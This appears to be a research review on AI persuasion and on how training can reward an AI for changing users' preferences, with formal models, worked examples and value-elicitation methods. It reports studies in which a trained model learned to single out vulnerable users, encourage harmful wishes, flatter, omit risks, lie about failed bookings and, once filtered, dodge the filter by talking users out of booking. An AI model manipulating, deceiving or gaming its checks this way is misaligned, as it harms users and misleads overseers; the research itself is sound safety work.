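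Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI has shown superhuman persuasion in experiments but no visible persuasive effect in public life. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people per 100,000 voters texted. Republicans paid for about 90% of the $187 million spent on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli adds that the first five covert influence operations OpenAI documented gained no traction with real audiences.

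The reply rates are the strongest evidence in this case because they measure the bottleneck directly. The election results are much weaker evidence, since a polling error has many possible causes and could hide a small effect in either direction. All these examples also involve strangers trying to get someone's attention, which an assistant that people consult every day already has. Tadepalli deliberately sets aside other routes to influence, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

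On the opposing side, the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* points out that even modestly persuasive messages become a problem when anyone can produce them in large volumes. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is trivial for one person, or less than one point on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. But averaging over many people removes most random error and preserves a shift in a common direction. If a city surveyed separate samples of 10,000 residents before and after such a shift, chance alone would typically change the average by about 0.014 standard deviations, so the shift would look like a genuine change in public opinion.

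Whether the effect keeps growing depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose an assistant adds 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, and a share *k* of the accumulated shift survives to the next period. The total then approaches 0.034 / (1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.4, roughly the share of GPT-4o's effect that remained after one month, the total levels off below 0.06. If nothing faded, the shift would grow by about 0.22 a year and exceed the effect of Kalla's single open conversation in under two years. The evidence on fading supports the lower figure for policy attitudes, but it comes from people who had only one conversation.

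Sharma and colleagues suggest another way for small effects to last. Someone who acts on a judgment that isn't really their own may end up in a job or relationship that reflects it, and being in that situation may then sustain the change after they have forgotten the conversation. This fits Schwartz's observation that people come to value what their circumstances let them attain. Nobody has yet followed users long enough to measure this effect.

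The argument about adding up also depends on an assistant pushing everyone the same way. The AI's advice to spend less did roughly that, but political answers may vary from user to user. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the system's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). The result, according to the rest of the title, "Depends on who's asking!" If an assistant leans towards each user's existing politics, the public average may hardly move, while people on both sides may become harder for anyone else to persuade. This would be a political version of the value lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues model.

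## Formal models of an AI that can change its own target

In most of these experiments, the chatbots argued for a side because researchers had told them to. Training can produce the same behaviour without that instruction if it rewards a system for satisfying preferences that the system can influence.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives an early account of the problem. Suppose a news site grades its recommendation system on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can score better by learning what people like, or by changing the audience to one whose clicks are easier to predict. For example, inflammatory stories might drive moderate readers away and leave a more uniform audience.

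Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if training would teach the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. When a system learns only from its immediate score, training doesn't reward it for the later benefit of changing its users, so the incentive is present but hidden.

Developers can reveal such an incentive by accident, just by changing how they select models, without changing what they score. In each round of a simple game, a system could give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. Systems trained only on the current round almost never did so. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many copies now made the trade, although each was still trained only on the current round. On a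 simulated news site, the same procedure made users' interests drift faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues add that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from creating an incentive to preserve them. They usually favour removing the incentive to change them, since people should remain free to respond to good arguments.

### Preferences that change along with the world

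*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest treatment. It starts from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of decisions made in sequence, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a *reward function* that scores each step. In this model, the reward function never changes.

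Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds the person's *cognitive state*, *θ*, which is everything that affects how the person judges the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world. Because *θ* includes more than values, it can change without the person's values changing.

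Let *R*(*θ*, *t*) be the score that a person in state *θ* gives to what happens at step *t*. People can judge a step from a state they won't be in when it happens, as when someone says today that they don't want to be flattered into a purchase next year. A system's total score is the sum of *R*(*θ*, *t*) over all steps, but designers must choose which *θ* to use. If one course of action is best according to every state the person could reach, the choice of *θ* doesn't matter. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

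In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. The original Bob gives each step of doing nothing 10 points and each step of showing him the theories −100. The conspiracy theorist gives doing nothing −100 and showing him the theories 100. Each version of Bob thinks his own scores are right for both of them.

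They then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is slumped on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once energised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the original Bob and the energised Diana. No formula that uses only the scores can produce both judgements, because the two problems are mathematically identical.

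### Why standard training can reward influence

Many recommendation systems learn from clicks, which record what users want at the moment they click. Training such a system to maximise clicks over many steps therefore roughly maximises the sum of *R*(*θ*ₜ, *t*), where *θ*ₜ is the user's state at step *t*. In Bob's case, doing nothing for three steps earns 30 points. Showing him conspiracy theories at all three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so training would favour changing him.

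Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers. These people judge an answer after reading it, so the training resembles maximising the sum of *R*(*θ*ₕ, *t*), where *θ*ₕ is their state at the end. An answer can then score well because it flatters the judge or hides its faults. The resemblance is loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on treating each fragment of text as a step that might change the reader. The incentive is also to influence the paid annotator, who is usually not the person who later uses the chatbot.

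A third approach is to learn someone's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them over a long period. This resembles maximising the sum of *R*(*θ*₀, *t*), where *θ*₀ is the person's initial state. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging a client's unhealthy thoughts when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Relearning his preferences later may not help, because by then he may say he wants to stay as he is. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a personalised assistant also treats preferences as fixed when it uses its current inferences about its user as its target.

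### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's cognitive state develops when the system acts with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal way of pursuing it changes that development, even as a side effect.

A system's *horizon* is the number of future steps that its training takes into account. A longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives the benefits of influence more time to outweigh the initial loss. In Bob's case, for example, influence yields −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps and inaction yields 20, so influence is worthwhile only when the horizon is at least three steps.

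Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for systems that maximise the scores a person gives at the time. It covers finite problems without randomness, in which the person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can achieve a higher long-run average score after the change than is possible without it, the best policy for any sufficiently long horizon is to cause the change. Any loss from causing it occurs only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

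A system that optimizes only one step ahead will use clickbait, because it gets a click now and loses the user's trust only later. A system with a longer horizon may avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a system find ways to make people addicted, which work only over time.

The horizon can also be hard to identify. A recommender might choose each video by predicting how much longer the user will stay in the session watching videos. It makes only one choice at a time, but if developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, its behaviour approaches that of a system that plans the whole session.

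### Eight notions of alignment

Since no horizon removes every unwanted incentive, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Notion | What the system maximises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score from the person at that step | Rewards changing people into those who give higher scores |
| Final reward | All steps' scores from the person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so permits any influence that leaves the person satisfied |
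| Initial reward | All steps' scores from the person at the start | Locks in old preferences, and can still change people |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score from the person as they would have been without the system | Can't help people improve on that path, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's cognitive state to develop as it would have anyway | Often permits only inaction |
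| Myopic reward | The next step's score from the person now | Permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | All steps' scores from one state that designers consider correct | Designers may choose badly, and the system can still move people away from that state |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | No single sum: every reachable state must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one state without being worse for another | Often permits only inaction |

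An assistant that optimises a person's initial preferences can still have reason to change them, as a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. An assistant that maximises the scores given by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though once he is a poet, he scores every step −10. Maximising natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone.

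The last notion, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits influence that every version of a person would accept. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider indecision the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. For Bob and Diana, the notion recommends that the assistant do nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that it would probably recommend inaction in many real cases too. One reason is that the influence must be acceptable to every version of themselves the person could become, including versions that only manipulation would produce.

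Real-time reward also adds up scores from different versions of a person as if they used the same scale. Suppose someone's original self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while their influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. But influence keeps the person in the influenced state, where it scores 20, more than the 5 the original self gives to inaction. A system that maximises real-time reward therefore keeps influencing them, against the wishes of both selves.

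Several of the notions also depend on knowing what would have happened without the system. Without the chatbot, Ana might have spent the week reading newspaper stories about robberies, which would also have influenced her. Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know all of a person's possible reward functions and what causes each change from one to another. Even with that knowledge, choosing among the eight notions requires an ethical judgement about whose view should count and when.

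### An invented example with resistance

In Carroll and colleagues' examples, attempts at influence always succeed. Their model also allows attempts to fail, so it can represent how firmly people hold their values. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose Ana puts freedom before security (priority A), and her satisfaction with a planning assistant's plans is 6 out of 10. If she came to put security before freedom (priority B), her satisfaction would be 9 out of 10, perhaps because plans for that priority are easier to write. An attempt to persuade her subtracts 1 point and fails with probability *s*, so *s* measures her resistance.

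If training scores the assistant by Ana's final preferences, the expected result of one attempt is:

6*s* + 9(1 − *s*) − 1 = 8 − 3*s*

Without an attempt, the result is 6. Trying is therefore better when 3(1 − *s*) is greater than 1, that is, when *s* is below two thirds.

If training uses her initial preferences instead, the result depends on how someone who holds A would rate plans made for someone who holds B. If the rating is 2, one attempt yields 6*s* + 2(1 − *s*) − 1 = 1 + 4*s*, which is at most 5.

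| Ana's resistance | One attempt, judged by final preferences | One attempt, judged by first preferences | No attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 6 |
| *s* = 0.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6 |

Training on final preferences would thus teach the assistant to change weakly held values and leave strongly held ones alone, although nobody designed it to target particular people.

Training on first preferences removes the reward for persuasion but creates a reward for resisting changes that Ana would welcome. Suppose she thinks for herself, is about to adopt B, and will then insist on security-first plans. Those plans are worth only 2 by her first preferences. If the assistant loses 1 point for trying to talk her out of the change and succeeds with probability *p*, its expected score from trying is 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 1 = 1 + 4*p*, which is higher than 2 whenever *p* is above one quarter.

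How well resistance protects Ana also depends on the horizon. If one successful attempt raised her satisfaction in each of ten later sessions, trying would be worthwhile when 30(1 − *s*) is greater than 1, so the threshold would rise from two thirds to about 0.97. This assumes that the change lasts, but most of the shifts in policy attitudes in earlier experiments faded within months, so the threshold would be lower if the sessions were far apart.

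### A model that learned to single out users

Something similar has happened in training, though with users simulated by other models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on these users' positive and negative ratings. In therapy-style chats, some users approved when the model encouraged harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, so a developer checking only those scores would have missed the problem.

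These users differed in what they rewarded, not in how firmly they held their values, and they already wanted the harmful thing. Another of the paper's settings is a closer parallel, because its users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users chose the harmful action. But every user in that setting gave feedback that the model could exploit, so the setting did not test whether the model would single out undecided users.

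When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree with them strongly, however extreme their views. Flattery may often be an easier way to win approval than persuasion. In Ana's case, praising her love of freedom might raise her score from 6 to 8 with no risk of failure, and the assistant would then have much less to gain from changing her values.

In a setting where the model lied about failed bookings, Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. The researchers also tried training over up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. Their experiments therefore don't test the prediction that longer horizons make influence more rewarding.

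### Repeated attempts and unknown resistance

In the example, the assistant had only one attempt. If it can try again and Ana's resistance stays the same after each failure, it faces the same choice each time, so the threshold remains two thirds. Below that threshold, the best policy is to keep trying until it succeeds. At *s* = 0.5 this takes two attempts on average, for an expected score of 9 − 2 = 7.

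Her resistance could also fall, which is plausible because conversations with AI have lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs. Suppose one failed attempt reduces *s* from 0.8 to 0.4. The first attempt has an expected loss of 0.4 points, but it fails 80% of the time, and a second attempt then has an expected gain of 0.8. Together they yield 6 − 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.8) = 6.24, which is more than the 6 from making no attempt. A system that plans two attempts ahead would therefore try to change a value that a system planning only one would leave alone. Her resistance could instead rise, since people who believe they have resisted a strong argument tend to become more certain.

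The assistant may not know *s* either. Suppose half its users have a resistance of 0.5 and half 0.8, and it can't tell them apart. The average is 0.65, just below the threshold, so trying to persuade everyone gains 0.05 points per user, and people with firm values face the same pressure as everyone else. If the assistant could tell the groups apart, it would try to persuade only the less resistant half and gain 0.25 points per user, averaged over both groups. Certainty ratings that a city collected to protect people's values could help an assistant identify the less resistant users, to the extent that the ratings predict resistance.

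### Limiting how much a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran propose letting a system try to improve people's wellbeing while restricting how it may change them. One restriction limits how much and how fast people's preferences may change relative to a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

In the example, if A counts as 0 and B as 1, one attempt shifts Ana's expected position by 1 − *s*. An attempt is worth making for the assistant only when this shift exceeds one third, so capping the shift at one third would block every such attempt. With ten later sessions, the cap would have to be one thirtieth. Enforcing either cap requires an estimate of *s*, and a cap that low would also stop the assistant from helping Ana make a change she wanted.

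Another restriction requires that people still endorse what happened when they look back at the end. This offers little protection against successful persuasion, because once Ana holds B, she would rate the result 9 out of 10. A third restriction forbids the system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out persuading Ana with invented crime figures but not with a selection of true stories.

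Kanwal and Tran propose that a system unsure of what someone values should keep that person's options open. For example, an assistant that couldn't tell how firmly Ana put freedom first might recommend a short trial of cameras at one station, which the city could easily end, instead of a ten-year contract for every station.

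## How to elicit values that AI can influence

An assistant can take care with a weakly held value only if someone has identified it as weak. A single survey answer can't show this, and a conversation long enough to show it may change the value. Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with this problem but have only partly tested most of them.

### Asking more than once

If the city asks Ana the same question several times, it can treat her most common answer as her view. Suppose she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, about the rate Boerstler and colleagues found for some of their hardest kidney choices. If her lapses are independent, at least two of three answers will match her usual one about 95% of the time. With three rounds, the city can also use Heise's method to estimate how much of the change in answers across all residents is noise.

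However, asking each person the same question repeatedly can't settle a close vote. For one pair of patients, 53% of all choices went to the first patient, and participants departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. If that rate was the same whichever patient they usually favoured, about 54% of participants usually favoured the first, because (0.53 − 0.14) / (1 − 2 × 0.14) = 0.54. But only 52 people took part, so this majority could easily disappear in another sample, however often each person answered.

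Studies that question people repeatedly also lose participants. In the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 participants passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three or more sessions and 132 completed five. Those who stay may be unusually patient or interested in the subject.

The main objection to asking people the same questions repeatedly is that their answers can show that they changed but not why. If Keswani and colleagues' participants came to consider fewer features because they were tired, an AI should learn from their earlier choices, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should learn from the later ones. Some training methods give more weight to recent choices, which suits people who are still forming their preferences but also amplifies the effect of any recent persuasion by a chatbot.

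### Recording how firmly people hold each answer

The city could also ask Ana how sure she is that she puts freedom before security, how sure she is that this order is right, how much she cares about the cameras, and how far she sees them as a moral issue. It should store these ratings separately, since an average would hide the differences between them.

Common training methods have no place for such ratings. Many of them learn from people's choices between two answers, using this model:

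probability of choosing A over B = *σ*(*β* × (reward of A − reward of B))

Here *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability, and *β* sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice. If A's reward is 1 point higher, someone with a *β* of 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time, and someone with a *β* of 3 chooses it 95% of the time. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods use the same *β* for every person and question, which treats all judgments as equally confident. It proposes modelling differences in strength instead. But *β* describes only how decisively people choose, so it can't distinguish a moral conviction from a habit.

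The evidence for recording certainty and moral conviction comes mostly from Luttrell and Togans's surveys, in which nobody challenged people's attitudes. It is much less clear whether these ratings predict resistance to a chatbot.

The ratings can also change. Conversations with AI have lowered people's confidence, and short moral essays have raised nearly every measure of strength within minutes. The city should therefore date each rating and not assume it still holds later. It should also keep the ratings away from any assistant that talks with residents, because the assistant could use them to choose whom to target.

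### Asking before people talk with the AI

A survey taken before residents use the assistant gives the city a baseline that the assistant could not have influenced. Yun and colleagues similarly recommend that chatbots ask users what they think before interpreting their values, so that users don't simply accept the chatbot's interpretation. They based this recommendation on 20 interviews and did not test it.

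It is too late to measure many people's values before they are exposed to AI. Many already use chatbots, and someone who has never used one may still read text that an AI wrote. The city could instead record when each resident began using the assistant, which subjects they discussed and whether the assistant argued for a side.

The city can't tell from a log of residents' questions whether the assistant changed their priorities, since residents who ask about crime may already be worried about it. It could get better evidence by introducing the assistant in randomly chosen districts first. If the share of residents who put security first rose by 6 percentage points in those districts and by 2 points elsewhere, the assistant probably accounted for about 4 points. Those 4 points would include both residents who had learned something true and residents the assistant had misled.

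Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. Seventeen of Yun and colleagues' 20 participants worried about companies using such technology to build profiles of people's values. The city needs only the dates and the survey answers to estimate the assistant's effect across districts, so it could leave the conversations out of its records.

### Asking again after arguments on both sides

A baseline shows what people thought before the assistant reached them, but not what they would think after hearing a serious argument. The city could give residents the best case for and against the cameras, ask them again a few weeks later, and rely most on the answers that stayed the same. This tests resistance to persuasion directly instead of predicting it from ratings.

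Deliberative polls, in which organisers bring together a sample of the public to discuss an issue, offer a precedent. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that these polls give participants balanced briefing materials so that everyone starts from shared information. They suggest that an AI could do something similar, drawing on sources that people have vetted beforehand, but warn of a fine line between improving a discussion and "cooking the books".

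Balance is hard to define. One briefing may be much more persuasive than another of the same length. Organisers could test each briefing separately and revise both until they moved readers equally. But if the evidence favours one side, equally persuasive briefings would hide that from residents.

Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the arguments. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, some moral ratings switched sides although nobody had argued with the participants. The city would therefore need a comparison group that answered twice without reading the briefings. Even then, it could estimate how many residents the arguments had swayed, but not which ones.

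The main objection to this procedure is that it may discard values because people have little practice defending them. Maio and Olson's work suggests that many people who care about equality have few arguments ready. Letting them prepare first, as in inoculation, would make the test fairer but might also strengthen the value the city was trying to measure. Fewer values will also survive a more persuasive arguer, so a value that withstands a printed briefing may not withstand an AI that can answer every reply.

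### Asking for the reasons behind a choice

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. This fits the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. If the city knows that Ana opposes cameras because she wants people to be able to travel unobserved, and she later changes her answer, it can ask whether she did so because she learned a new fact or because she now cares less about unobserved travel.

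*Moral graph elicitation* is the most developed method of this kind. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried it with 500 Americans recruited to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three difficult messages that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what a chatbot should consider when replying.

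The method follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and has a quiet enough room for an intimate talk. Being open is only a practical requirement, but intimacy is part of what the person values about friendship.

When a participant answered with a slogan, the interviewer asked what good thing the slogan protected, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The interviewer then wrote a *values card*, a summary of what the person paid attention to when making choices, which the person could edit. Ana might start with "no cameras" and finish with a card about letting people move around the city without explaining themselves. Her neighbour thinks cameras fail in poor light, which is only an instrumental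 reason, so the interviewer would have to ask what he wants the cameras to achieve. In the trial, 97% of participants produced a card.

GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages, which also counts indirect support. If people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, both judgments raise C's score.

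About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their value's place on the graph was fair. They were as likely to endorse values from a different message (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that most cards sound good to most people, just as people rate equality and other widely shared values highly.

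Klingefjord and colleagues call a target robust if a well-resourced outsider would find it hard to influence. They expect values cards to meet this standard because people draw them from choices they have made, which a rousing speech can't easily supply. Their evidence is that people who began with ideological slogans felt as well represented at the end as everyone else. This shows that the interview did not alienate them, but nobody tested whether a persuader could have changed their cards.

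The most serious objection is that GPT-4 conducted the interviews, drafted the cards and wrote the stories. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing other participants a story in which someone moves from the second value back to the first. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrows would depend more on the storytelling than on anyone's values. The researchers hope to replace the invented stories with ones from participants' own lives.

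Giving reasons also takes people more effort. The trial took a median of 15 minutes, much longer than ticking a box. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) warns that such methods put the burden of explaining values on communities, and that those with fewer resources to take part may end up with systems that fit them less well.

### When a chatbot conducts the interview

Chatbots make long interviews cheap. According to *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), chatbot surveys have produced more informative answers than ordinary web forms, and recent AI interviewers have obtained answers comparable to human interviewers' at much lower cost. But researchers have mostly judged the answers and paid less attention to what the interviewer does from moment to moment. The interviewer's behavior matters when the questions are about values, because a follow-up question can suggest what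 a good answer would be.

People may not notice when an interviewer's questions lead them. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, but such ratings are weak evidence of impartiality because leading questions work best when they sound neutral.

Yun and colleagues studied what happens when an AI tells people what they value. Participants talked with a chatbot that had no instructions to ask about values, and an AI later guessed their questionnaire answers from the chats, giving a reason for each guess. In a blind comparison, 5 of the 20 participants thought the profile based on the AI's guesses represented them better than the one based on their own answers.

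Some people had good reasons to revise their answers. One had misread several questions about leadership. Another had rated caring for nature highly, but admitted after seeing the AI's low rating that she did little about it. That might be a useful correction, though people can value something without acting on it.

Another participant had given living in a secure and stable country a 5 out of 6. The subject had never come up, so the AI gave it a 2 and wrote on his behalf that he didn't really think about it. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true." The AI's fluent explanation had made him doubt his own answer. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily.

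An interview can therefore change the values it measures, as Maio and Olson's work and the choice-blindness experiments also suggest. Yun and colleagues' evidence consists mostly of what people said as they looked at the results, so it can't show how large or lasting the changes are.

To test whether an AI interview influences the values it reports, researchers could have everyone complete a values questionnaire, then randomly assign people to see the AI's profile of them, the same profile with some scores altered, or no profile. A second questionnaire a few weeks later would show how far people's answers had moved towards each version. If they moved as far towards the altered scores as towards the genuine ones, the interview would be changing people's answers instead of measuring values they already held.

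Until someone runs such a test, an interviewer should get the person's own answer before offering an interpretation, and the city should keep both the answer and the interpretation. Yun and colleagues also recommend that an AI give reasons for and against its interpretation, say how uncertain it is, and link to the remarks it relied on. Ana could then see that a low score for security was based on one joke about police helicopters.

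### Deliberating in groups

People can also examine their values together. A group discussion exposes each person to reasons that one interviewer might never raise, and the other members have to live with the result. But human-led discussion is slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how public consultation helped the United States design a fairer system for allocating kidneys, a process that took 20 years.

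The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In experiments, up to five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and returned the leading statements. Participants ranked these themselves, criticised the winner and then voted on revised versions.

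People endorsed these statements more than statements by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority views extra weight. In a representative British sample, the groups' positions shifted in the same direction on some topics.

If views shift, the city needs to know whether the participants or the mediator caused the shift. Tessler and colleagues report no statistical relationship between bias in the mediator's statements and changes in belief. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a small effect, and a different model might behave differently.

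*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which AI facilitators joined live group discussions about allocating money to charities. The facilitators did not significantly change how much people agreed, but they steered groups towards particular charities. Participants still consistently preferred having a facilitator, so checking only agreement and satisfaction would have missed the influence.

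AI facilitation can improve decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), it raised the share of groups that picked the correct candidate from 33% to 57%. The researchers could measure this improvement because the task had a right answer. If a facilitator leads residents to put security before freedom, there is no right answer to show whether it helped them think or pushed them toward that view. The city could at least assign different AI models and human facilitators to groups at random, then check whether the groups' conclusions depended on which facilitator they had.

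Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews the argument that a system built to find consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and concludes that people must be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. A group statement also leaves out much about people's values. Ana may approve a sentence about "proportionate safety measures" that her neighbour reads as permission for cameras. The city should keep each person's own answers from before and after the discussion alongside the statement.

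### Filter, weight or caution flag

If the city has used some of these procedures and knows how firmly residents hold their answers, it could use that information as a *filter*, so that the assistant serves only values that have proved robust. This would exclude passing moods from the target, but it would leave undecided residents with little say. It would also let someone remove a value from the target just by making people unsure of it.

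Filtering out unstable answers would also discard useful information. Boerstler and colleagues note that hard choices, where people are least consistent, reveal the most about how they decide. Suppose someone always gives a kidney to a patient who would gain 20 more years of life over one with an extra child to support. This shows only that the person gives 20 years more weight than one child. To learn how many years it takes to outweigh a child, researchers have to find where the person begins to hesitate, and the filter would remove the answers near that point as unstable.

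The city could instead use strength as a weight, so that firm answers count for more. Some training methods already weight people's judgments by other measures. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more influence to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. That makes sense when disagreement suggests error, but on questions of value it would reduce the influence of comparisons on which people sincerely differ.

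Weighting by conviction creates another problem. Suppose 60 residents mildly favour a proposal and get a weight of 1 each, while 40 firmly oppose it and get a weight of 2 each.

| Situation | Total for X | Total against X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city counts heads | 60 | 40 | X wins |
| The city weights by certainty | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 2 = 80 | X loses |
| An AI lowers opponents' weight to 1.4 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1.4 = 56 | X wins |
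| An AI raises supporters' weight to 1.4 instead | 60 × 1.4 = 84 | 40 × 2 = 80 | X wins |

In the last two rows, the AI reverses the result although nobody has changed sides. Weights let a persuader win by making opponents less sure instead of changing their minds, and here any average weight below 1.5 is enough. How much a drop in confidence would lower the weight depends on the formula the city used.

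Residents could also exploit the weights by overstating their certainty. If all 60 supporters claimed to be as certain as the opponents, X would win by 120 to 80. Tessler and colleagues raise this concern about systems that add up strengths of preference, and they doubt that these strengths can be compared directly between people. Rankings avoid both problems because they record only the order in which each person puts the options. The city could instead use certainty ratings from before residents used the assistant, but it would then count convictions that some people had since given up for good reasons. Even if everyone answered honestly, unequal weights might still be unfair.

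Third, strength can serve as a *caution flag*, which affects how the assistant behaves but not how much anyone's answer counts. Where values are weak, the assistant asks before acting, avoids steering people, and follows Kanwal and Tran's proposal to keep their options open. In the example, the city would still count everyone's answer equally, but the supporters' low certainty would be a reason to try X on a small scale first.

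Tessler and colleagues similarly suggest that AI mediators could ask a person clarifying questions when they are uncertain about that person's preferences. But a system can be confident about a person who is undecided. For example, an assistant may predict with great confidence that Ana will say she can't decide. It would then not ask her anything, even though her indecision is the reason for caution. The flag therefore has to depend on her certainty as well as the system's.

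A caution flag gives a persuader less to gain from making people unsure. If an AI lowered the opponents' certainty, their 40 votes would still count in full, and the assistant would become more careful. The strength measures also don't need to be as accurate. If Ana's certainty rating is wrong, the city may ask her an unnecessary question, but it won't take away part of her vote. Researchers can't yet predict resistance to AI well, so the caution flag is the safest of the three uses.

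A persuader could still switch the flag off by making new supporters feel certain, so a sudden rise in certainty should raise the flag just as low certainty does. Someone who benefits from existing policy could keep the flag raised by spreading doubt, because delay leaves that policy in place. Every extra question also gives the assistant another chance to influence the answer, so the city should write the questions in advance and have somebody other than the assistant ask them.

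## Whose preferences count, and from what time

A caution flag can slow an assistant down, but when it acts, it still has to follow someone's preferences from a particular time. Suppose Owen lets an AI assistant order his groceries. In January he enjoys meat and sees nothing wrong with eating it. By March, after several long conversations with the assistant about farming, he believes it is wrong to kill animals for food. The assistant now has to renew or cancel his yearly order with a butcher.

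### One person at different times

The simplest rule is to serve Owen as he is in March. He is the one who will eat the food, and overriding him would treat him as unfit to run his own kitchen. But under this rule the assistant can in effect choose its own instructions by persuading him to give them.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein faced a similar problem with *nudges*, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any. They proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person, fully informed and thinking clearly, would be glad of it afterwards. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later pointed out that this test fails when the nudge changes what the person values. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives an extreme example, in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child.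 He comes to love the child more than anything else, so when he learns what the government did, he is glad it did so.

Asking the man beforehand as well would block that nudge, since he didn't want a child. But a person can approve of a choice both before and after making it, and it can still be bad for them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. Becoming a parent would lower those values to 12 and 8. They would choose parenthood in advance and wouldn't wish it undone afterwards, yet they would have a life they value at 12 instead of one they value at 120.

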